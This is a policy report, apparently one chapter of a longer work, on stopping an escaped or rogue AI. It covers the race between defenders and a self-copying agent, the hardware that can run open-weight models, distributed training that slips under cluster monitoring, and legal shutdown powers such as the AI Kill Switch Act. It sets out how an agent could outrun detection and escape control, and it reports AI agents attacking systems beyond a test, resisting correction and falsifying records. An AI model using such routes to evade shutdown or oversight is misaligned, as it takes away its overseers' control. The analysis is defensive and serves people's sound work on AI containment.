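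Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003. While the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows, an unknown programmer released another worm, Welchia, which used the same flaw to enter computers, delete Blaster and install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic searching for new machines that it clogged networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. Welchia was much simpler than any hunter/killer AI would be, and Blaster had no way to resist removal.

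Vermeer calls using software to hunt down a rogue AI a more targeted but speculative option. The software's makers could lose control of it, and nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent. If it could break into any machine and copy itself, it would have the same abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous. A tool that only told owners their machines were infected would be safer, but it would depend on them to act.

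Vermeer judges that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends preventing such a spread and planning with other countries beforehand. Gruetzemacher takes a similar view of the harm these measures would cause. He puts shutting down critical infrastructure such as power in his most severe class of response, where governments accept catastrophic damage to avoid extinction. He reviewed Vermeer's paper, so his agreement isn't fully independent.

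### Stopping the system before it restarts elsewhere

The local measures can work only if people find the system and stop it before it runs elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues state this as a condition of their whole analysis. They add that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, which is more than the simplified tests published so far have shown.

The race can be written as a comparison of two times. Defenders need

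*detection + location + authorisation + shutdown < copying + restarting elsewhere*

with both sides measured from the moment the agent starts to copy itself. Suppose they detect the copying after 30 minutes, take an hour to find the machine, need no court order because the operator cooperates, and switch it off ten minutes later. They finish in 1 hour 40 minutes. A one-terabyte transfer over a 1-gigabit line takes 2 hours 13 minutes, so they win by about half an hour. If the agent first compresses the weights to 250 gigabytes, the transfer takes 33 minutes and they probably lose, unless it has trouble finding a suitable machine at the other end.

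If detection took six days, as it did in July, every later step would be irrelevant. The same would be true if the utility cut the grid supply promptly but generators kept the machine running for another day. Faster legal orders would help only after someone had found the machine.

Data-centre operators can also make model weights take longer to copy out by limiting a machine's outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, sending one terabyte of weights would take more than nine days, and sending a compressed copy would take more than two. The machine could still send about 200 answers of 1,000 words each every second, because text needs so little capacity. The limit would have to be set in separate network equipment, since an agent with administrator access to its own machine could remove a limit set there.

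## Small clusters and personal devices

Small clusters and personal devices raise the technical objection to containing AI through its hardware that is hardest to answer. A trained AI model needs so little hardware to run that a copy might be in an office or a spare room, and the amount needed keeps falling. A data-centre operator can limit traffic or cut power only in its own building.

### A trillion parameters on eight chips

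The French company Mistral released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. Mistral treats the difficulty of cutting off access to the model as a selling point. Its executive Pierre Stock, quoted in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, said nobody would ever be able to cut off access, because copies of the weights would be all over the internet.

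The model has about 1,050 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The last column shows how many Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, would hold the weights.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips |
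|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 gigabytes | 15 |
| 8 | 1,050 gigabytes | 8 |
| 4 | 525 gigabytes | 4 |

These are minimums. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, says the actual 4-bit file is about 610 gigabytes, probably because parts of the model are kept at higher precision. Holding it would take five H200s, or four of the newer B200 or B300 chips, which have more memory. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The examples in Mistral's documentation all use eight chips, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral also describes running the 8-bit version of an earlier 675-billion-parameter model on a server with eight H200s, although five would hold its weights.

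At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, an eight-chip server costs $400,000. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but many companies and criminal groups could. Nvidia rates its eight-H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, about the same as a fast home charger for an electric car. Running at that rate for a full day uses 245 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $37 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An electricity company would struggle to tell such a server from a small workshop, though neighbours might notice the noise of its fans.

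Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips, according to Lautier, and Barnett puts the number for a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000. A ban on unmonitored clusters of more than 1,000 chips would have covered Mistral's training run, but the limit would have to be 125 times lower to cover an eight-chip server running the trained model.

### Total and active parameters

Developers often advertise the much smaller number of active parameters, which is 52 billion for Mistral Large 4. The model contains 128 specialised parts called experts but, according to news.at, uses only four of these and one shared expert for each fragment of text. It therefore does about a twentieth of the arithmetic that using every parameter would take.

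This doesn't make the file smaller. The next fragment may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them available. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory a model needs, while the number of active parameters has more effect on its speed and electricity use.

An owner whose computer has too little memory for a model can leave some of its experts on a disk and load them when needed. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*, a post on a personal blog, mentions trillion-parameter models running this way on a Mac with 96 gigabytes of memory. But it can be very slow. At 4 bits each, 52 billion active parameters take up 26 gigabytes, and a fast disk reads about 7 gigabytes per second. If the computer had to read everything from the disk, each token would take almost four seconds and a 500-word answer about 40 minutes. An agent that had to write a million tokens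 would need six weeks. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would speed this up. Someone who wants one answer may not mind the wait, but it would badly handicap an agent trying to act faster than defenders.

### Smaller models with similar abilities

Some capable models are easier to run than Mistral Large 4. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an index. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* published these index scores in October. The chip counts are for the weights alone.

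| Model | Total parameters | Index score | H200 chips at 8 bits | H200 chips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,000 billion | 46 | 8 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 45 | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 44 | 20 | 10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 39 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1,050 billion | 38 | 8 | 4 |

GLM-5.3-Flash has less than a third as many parameters as the Mistral preview but scored higher, and the two tied on a separate index of cybersecurity tests. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes. That would fit easily in the memory of Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer that comes with up to 512 gigabytes.

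The official 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 is too big for the same Mac. Lautier reports that other programmers have compressed it to 302–378 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter and 233 gigabytes at 1 bit. These versions would fit, but nobody has published measurements of how much the extra compression degrades the model. A smaller model at 4 bits may well be the better choice.

### How far open models trail closed ones

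The most capable models are still closed, so their developers can withdraw them. Open-weight models catch up after a lag, which is roughly how long a government has before people can run a similar model on their own hardware.

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the leading closed model wasn't clearly better on an index of many tests. It counted the open model as caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5 percent of statistical reruns. Requiring a higher score outright would have increased the lag to six months. The average difference in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

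AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also gave models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

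The two organisations disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI's estimate is lower than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's is slightly higher than its earlier estimate of three months. Both could be right, because Epoch AI's index covers many abilities while AISI tested only hacking. Recent jumps in frontier models' abilities may widen the gap again. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

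The true lag may be longer than these figures. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That could turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. The analysis also cautions that private testers may rent open models from companies whose versions perform worse than the originals, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a newer test, which asks models to reason about photos of furniture assembly. A government that wants to prepare for a dangerous open-weight model should therefore expect to have months rather than years.

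### From servers to gaming cards

These comparisons mostly involve models that need a server. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

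Models for laptops have improved just as quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Over two years, the best model's score rose from about 10 to 47 (on a different scale from the table above). If it had doubled, as transistor counts do every two years under Moore's law, it would have reached only about 20. The laptops barely changed, so nearly all the improvement came from the models.

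Ahmad Osman, a speaker at a conference organised by AI Engineer (2026), predicts that an RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and calls this conservative. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, so his date would put the gaming card about two years behind the frontier. That is a much longer lag than Epoch AI estimates. Osman may be cautious, or small models may do better on short tests than on long, difficult jobs. A lag of six months to two years seems reasonable, with the longer end more likely for agents that must work unaided for hours.

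### Algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, eight chips could train an equally capable model in the same amount of time after six and a half years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, eight chips would be enough after 21 months.

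The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Comparing finished models on practical tests can show faster progress, because the results also reflect better data, new training stages and training on stronger models' answers. Some of those gains require a stronger model that someone has already trained at great expense, so a small group starting from nothing might not get all of them.

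*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models rather than training them. It finds that the price of achieving a given test result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of this decline comes from cheaper chips and competition between companies. To estimate the rest, the study looked only at open models and adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. This is close to the low estimate for training, but the two figures describe different costs.

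Neither figure directly measures how much memory a model will need, because a model that does less arithmetic per answer may still have a trillion parameters. The laptop results are better evidence on memory, since the models improved while the memory limit stayed almost the same.

Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Control over who can run such a model would fail earlier.

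### When tracking would reach offices and homes

Barnett's plan for restraining AI would leave small clusters unmonitored as long as no catastrophically dangerous model existed. If one did, the authorities would have to monitor every cluster able to run it. The smaller the machine needed to run the model, the more machines they would have to monitor.

| Smallest machine that runs the model | Typical owners | What the authorities would have to track |
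|---|---|---|
| Server with eight AI chips | Cloud companies, universities, larger firms | Every AI chip, including those in small installations |
| Desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory | Software firms, design studios, enthusiasts | Ordinary offices |
| Gaming card with 32 gigabytes | People who play games or edit video | Homes |
| Phone | Most adults | Almost everyone |

Barnett and colleagues hope that monitoring could exempt consumer computers unless dangerous models have spread or need very little compute. Their list of possible measures includes limits on sales of personal computers and gaming cards, and compulsory monitoring of some of these devices. They give these measures their lowest readiness rating, which means that no working prototypes exist. Barnett also suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. That would keep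 more eight-chip servers in large buildings but would not affect desktop computers.

Tracking servers is difficult but conceivable, since they are expensive and contain specialised chips. Gaming cards are harder to track because manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, nearly all of them for harmless purposes. An inspector who found one could not tell what it was used for without searching the owner's files. If a government waits until a dangerous model fits on a gaming card, it will be too late to contain the model by tracking hardware.

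### Phones, home computers and robots

Phones already run small models. The blog post on Kimi and Gemma describes a version of Google's Gemma 4 that works on a phone in airplane mode and can operate other software. Such models are far weaker than those that need a server, but there are billions of phones, and their owners carry them everywhere. A phone could also run only an agent's harness and send the difficult work to a stronger model elsewhere.

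Several home computers can share a model that is too large for any one of them. In 2022 a research project called Petals split a model with 176 billion parameters among volunteers' graphics cards, each of which held a few layers. It produced about one token (a word or part of a word) per second, because the computation for each token had to pass from one computer to the next. That speed would be tolerable for a conversation but slow for an agent. If an authority shut down one of the computers, the work would be interrupted until another took over its layers.

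A model that controls a robot can act in the physical world without a person's help. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025 for $3,499, has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 130 watts. It could hold a model with around 200 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, though robots usually need smaller models that react faster. Cutting the network would stop a robot controlled from a distant server, but not one with the model on board. That robot would still need a charger, often within a few hours if it is like today's humanoid robots.

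### Distributed training

Limits on cluster size depend on developers needing thousands of chips in one place to train a powerful model. Ordinary training needs this because the chips combine their corrections to the model after every round, perhaps every few seconds, over very fast links. In distributed training, each site corrects its own copy of the model for many rounds before exchanging the accumulated changes with the other sites. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. With eight groups of chips, it worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, although the models were tiny by today's standards.

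If a site sends changes for 1,050 billion parameters at 4 bits each, it has to transfer 525 gigabytes, which takes about 70 minutes over a 1-gigabit line. If a round takes ten seconds, sending the changes after every round would leave the chips idle almost all the time. But if the site sent them every 500 rounds, or about every 83 minutes, it could send one batch of changes while working on the next.

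A developer might then try to spread the work of Mistral's 3,800 chips over 475 sites with eight chips each, all below the size that triggers monitoring. But eight chips have too little memory to train a model as large as Mistral Large 4. Training has to store corrections and running averages as well as weights, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter in total. Mistral Large 4 would need 16,800 gigabytes, or 120 H200s, at every site. An eight-chip site could train a model with only about 70 billion parameters. Developers could split each copy of the model across several sites, but those sites would have to exchange data constantly.

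Barnett therefore mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response, which might be enough. If it weren't, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to inspect many more places. Internet providers could also look for the regular large transfers that distributed training produces, though a competent developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for the organisers. Distributed training reduces the need for fast links but not for chips, so the organisers would still have to acquire thousands of chips, which gives investigators another way to find the project.

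### What a few servers can't do

Someone with one hidden server can run a dangerous model, but the server limits how much work the model can do. One copy of the weights can handle many requests at the same time, so there may be many more agents than copies. Suppose an eight-chip server can run one copy and 50 agents. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips could run 12,500 copies and 625,000 agents. A project that needs a million days of one agent's work would take the cluster less than two days and the server about 55 years.

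Control over large clusters therefore limits how much harm a model can do in a given time, even when it can't prevent people from using the model. It also means defenders can use the newest closed models, on far more chips, to find and repair security flaws before an attacker with an older open model finds them. AISI describes the lag between open and closed models as time for this preparation. Efficiency gains don't remove this advantage, because they help large clusters too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

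More compute can make a model more capable as well as faster, because some models solve harder problems when they work on them for longer. Barnett notes that if reaching a dangerous level of ability this way takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that the authorities already monitor.

This reply has limits. By the same arithmetic, a job that would take one agent 1,000 days would occupy the hidden server for only 20. A hundred groups with one server each could run 5,000 agents, and a successful copy might rent or break into more machines. Long attempts at a single problem can also be cheap. AISI let models process up to 100 million fragments of text in each simulated network attack, which would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The model stalled around a third of the way through the attack, so for now its limited ability is a greater obstacle than the cost.

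### Harms that need only one copy

How much protection the control of large clusters gives depends on the harm.

| Harm | Does it need many copies? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Usually | It takes many experiments as well as many agents |
| Fraud or propaganda aimed at millions of people | Yes, if each victim gets a personal conversation | Every conversation uses compute |
| Separate attacks on thousands of organisations | Usually | Each network takes time to explore |
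| One break-in at a hospital or utility | No | A few agents can work on it for weeks |
| A worm that spreads by itself | No | The finished program runs without the model |
| Advice on making a pathogen or poison | No | The answer may be a few pages of text |

Barnett is most concerned about automated AI research, because a model that improves training methods makes later models cheaper to train. Restricting large clusters would slow this research considerably, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Small experiments would still be possible and might produce some useful improvements.

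Cutting off the model immediately may still be too late to stop a worm. Once the worm has spread to other people's computers, stopping it is like stopping a botnet, and the best protection is to have already patched the flaw it exploits. The months between the release of a closed model and an open equivalent help only if software companies publish patches in that time and their customers install them.

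Someone who gets advice from a model on making a pathogen or poison still needs materials, equipment and enough skill to use them. Governments already restrict some dangerous materials. The European Union, for example, bars the general public from buying hydrogen peroxide above a certain concentration because people can make explosives from it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, compare DNA orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These controls work whether the customer got the instructions from a model on a phone, a textbook or a colleague.

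DNA suppliers' screening of orders also has gaps that AI can widen. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that the screening software missed many of them. The software's makers issued an update that caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers outside the industry consortium may not screen at all, and laboratories can buy desktop machines that make short pieces of DNA. To stop a person with one copy of a model from obtaining dangerous DNA, governments would have to make screening compulsory and extend it to buyers of those machines.

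## Who may order a cut-off and what it costs

A technician may be able to switch off a server without having the right to do so. Officials who have that right may not know which server to choose. Governments can make DNA suppliers screen their orders because they already regulate many kinds of dangerous goods, but few laws give anyone similar power over a running AI system.

### Four questions about any stop

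Perez, the law professor who examined the order against Fable 5, treats stopping a machine as an institutional problem as well as an engineering one. He asks what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision, which are simple questions to answer for an escalator but not for an AI agent.

| Question | Escalator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
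| What can people interrupt? | The whole machine, with one button | One part at a time, while other parts may keep running |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present | The developer, the customer and the infrastructure companies, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A danger anyone can see | Mostly the company's own judgement, based on records the agent may have falsified |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Mainly the developer's, though customers and users may notice the harm first |

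Even on an escalator, a working stop button doesn't help unless someone presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

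Other machines are dangerous to stop. In July 2013 a fire broke out in the locomotive of an oil train parked above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions directed, but the engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. An order to stop an agent that controls physical equipment would have to specify what state to leave the equipment in.

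### Six places to stop an agent

Perez identifies six sites where someone could interrupt a running agent. Each has a different weakness, and no single company usually controls them all.

| Site | What an interruption does | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Commands the model has already issued | The model's developer |
| Connections to tools and services | Blocks one route to the outside | The harness may retry or find another route | The company using the agent |
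| The harness's server | Ends the agent's loop | The harness may start again elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | Ends answers to requests | The harness, with commands already sent | The model's developer |
| AI chips | Withholds the processors | Chips already in use, because export controls cover sales | The chipmaker or a regulator |
| Power supply | Switches off the equipment | Effects on outside systems | The utility or the data centre |

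The July attack on Hugging Face revealed another place to apply a cut-off. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing the store would have separated the agents from one another but left each one running.

Perez found no AI law or standard in force that covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on. Other laws can still apply to them. Police took over the Emotet botnet's servers, for example, without any law on AI. But these general laws don't specify who should act when an AI system is out of control, how much proof they need, or when the system may run again.

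### What 1,213 incidents can show

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

Each model read a summary and up to eight reports on every incident without seeing the other's answers. It recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance, and decided some of the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

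In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In the other 241, institutions usually stopped it.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical stop worked in real time | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 cases, someone had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, someone could have stopped the system if they had had the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases). For agents, the technology was missing more often than the legal authority, in 30 cases compared with 5.

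The 80 percent figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop dangerous AI in general, because a case in which someone quietly stops a system before it hurts anyone is unlikely to reach the database. The figure also depends on a strict definition of stopping, which excludes a company withdrawing a product after the harm is complete.

The coding is uncertain too. The models agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. The codes they agreed on can also be wrong. Perez checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

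Perez's finding that legal authority was usually what was missing depends heavily on one rule. He told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases classified as legal gaps. If those 249 cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 percent. Perez's own test lowers it only to 68 percent, because he reverses the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement.

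Agents account for about a tenth of the incidents, and only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political subject despite its operators' first corrections. The study is therefore good evidence that institutions matter, but it provides little evidence of whether they could stop an escaped model.

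### Stopping powers in Europe and Asia

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Thirteen of the forty are similar American statutes on companion chatbots, and counting them as one entry would make the result seven out of 28. He left out laws on other subjects that also apply to AI, such as vehicle codes, and his list is probably incomplete.

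Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a running system. The other four, from China, California and South Korea's newer AI law, apply to a service or to someone's use of it.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, makers of these systems will have to include a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. A company using such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority may press the button.

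The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order wouldn't reach copies of an open-weight model that other people had saved.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. An agency can send the request to users as well as developers, so in principle it could apply to someone running an open-weight model. But the government can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, and no single agency is in charge. Under the newer AI law, the science minister can order a company to end a violation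 only after an investigation, which may take too long in an emergency.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. Developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities may also order a suspension or recall.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law specific to AI lets an official stop a running system. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create that power. One supporter, Brad Carson, argued in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that nobody should deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch.

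The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets two thresholds. The computing power used to develop the AI system must be worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also operate the system and offer it to others, for example through a hosted service.

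At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, so Mistral would have had to run its 3,800 chips for a full year to bring Mistral Large 4 over the threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could change what they cover.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. It would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary could order it to act after determining that one of the following had occurred:

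- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- It did something its developer or operator hadn't intended, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escaped control, for instance by pursuing a goal nobody had intended or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

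The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one respect, since the Secretary may issue an order only after an incident. But the incident needn't have hurt anyone if the system concealed something or resisted a shutdown.

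The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The July attack began in a test, so OpenAI might have claimed this exclusion. The government could have replied that the test legally ended when the agents reached other companies' systems. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the public learned that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack, which may explain why the draft doesn't settle the point.

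An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill lists milder measures for the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider when writing the rules, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version. The text gives only this Secretary the power to order a shutdown, and requires consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Nextgov reports that those two officials would also receive the power, but this does not match the text.

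Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for lacking the required shutdown capability and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. At the higher rate, a company that earns $500 million a year from its system would owe that much in fines after 25 days.

Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill "this year" because closed models were already hacking companies (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In early October Perez listed it as H.R. 9917, with Moran as its only cosponsor and a House subcommittee considering it. It doesn't appear to have advanced since, and it will lapse if it isn't law by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

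### Keeping the weights as evidence

A company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did). The FTC made Everalbum delete its models, but *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, explains that after a dangerous incident, investigators need the model to determine what happened.

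Investigators may learn from logs that an agent broke into a database, but not what would make it do so again. With the weights, they could run the model repeatedly on the recorded inputs, then change one instruction or part of the harness at a time to find the cause. They could also look for dangerous behaviour that hadn't yet appeared. If police found a suspicious file elsewhere, they could compare it with the preserved weights to see whether the model had leaked. Engineers could test a repair before anyone restored the service.

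Without the weights, outsiders would have to rely much more on the company's explanation. But a thief could steal the preserved copy, or an employee could restart it. The bill doesn't specify how to store the copy. A company could encrypt it, keep it on a disconnected machine, and divide the key between itself and the government. Deleting the copy would remove the danger only if no other copies existed.

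### Copies that the developer doesn't run

The AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns large hosted services. The table shows how the Act's text applies to different people running a model that meets the computing threshold.

| Who runs the copy | Could the Secretary order them to stop? |
|---|---|
| A developer that sells access and earns $500 million from it | Yes |
| Another company that hosts an open-weight model for customers | Only if it also meets the revenue threshold |
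| A firm that runs the model only for its own staff | No, because it doesn't offer the model to others |
| A university or private user, for non-commercial purposes | No |
| A thief with a hidden server | No, unless the thief runs a very large business |
| A copy without an operator | No, because there is no company to order |

The Secretary could still tell the original developer to shut down its "technology". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, limited a similar duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The U.S. House bill has no such limit. If a court read the bill broadly, a large company that had published its weights might face an order it couldn't fully carry out, and other large companies might stop publishing theirs. The Secretary could prevent this through the rules, because the bill requires taking into account how developers make their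 weights available.

The bill also gives no power over the cloud company whose chips a stolen copy is using. Perez proposes emergency orders to compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. For an escaped copy, these orders would be more useful than another order to the developer. They would also affect businesses that had no part in making the model, so each order should name the activity to stop and limit disruption to other customers.

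### Mistaken and political orders

An official with the power to stop AI systems might act on poor evidence, or invent an emergency to punish a company that had criticised the government, so someone has to be able to overturn such an order quickly. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Asking wouldn't suspend the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

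Courts can't always repair the damage a shutdown order causes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the department issued another with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent.

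Perez would require each order to state its reasons and what must happen before the system may run again. An order would also expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't set an expiry date for orders or conditions for restarting. Adding them would make it harder for an official to use a temporary emergency to impose a permanent ban.

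An impostor could also misuse the power to stop an AI. In one case Perez describes, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system outside the agent should therefore check who sent a stop command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

### When stopping costs more than it saves

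A hospital that uses an AI model to sort urgent cases could lose access to it if the model is shut down for attacking a bank. The harm from a shutdown depends on how many people rely on the system and whether they can work without it.

An official could compare the costs with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the system will cause a disaster, *H* the harm from that disaster, *s* the share of the harm that the order would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. The order is worthwhile if

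*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a shutdown costs $50 million and would completely prevent a $10 billion disaster. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5 percent. If other copies are running elsewhere, so that the shutdown would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the chance has to be above 5 percent. A government should therefore be more reluctant to shut down a hosted service when criminals already have an equally capable open model. Officials would have only rough estimates of these numbers, and some harms, such as deaths, are hard to express in money.

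The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. This would require spending on staff training and backup systems that might never be needed, but it would let officials stop a dangerous system with less hesitation.

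### Control in few hands

A government agency able to cut off any AI system could decide which companies stay in business. If AI comes to do more of a country's work, the agency could use the same power against hospitals, newspapers or opposition parties. An intruder who stole the agency's credentials would gain this power too.

Dividing the power among several agencies reduces this danger but slows the response. Perez points out that the parties would have to agree on the order in which to act and check that every site had stopped. A sensible compromise would let one agency order a short suspension of a particular system but require a court or a second agency to approve anything longer or broader. A developer could still stop its own model at any time.

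### Tools that defenders need

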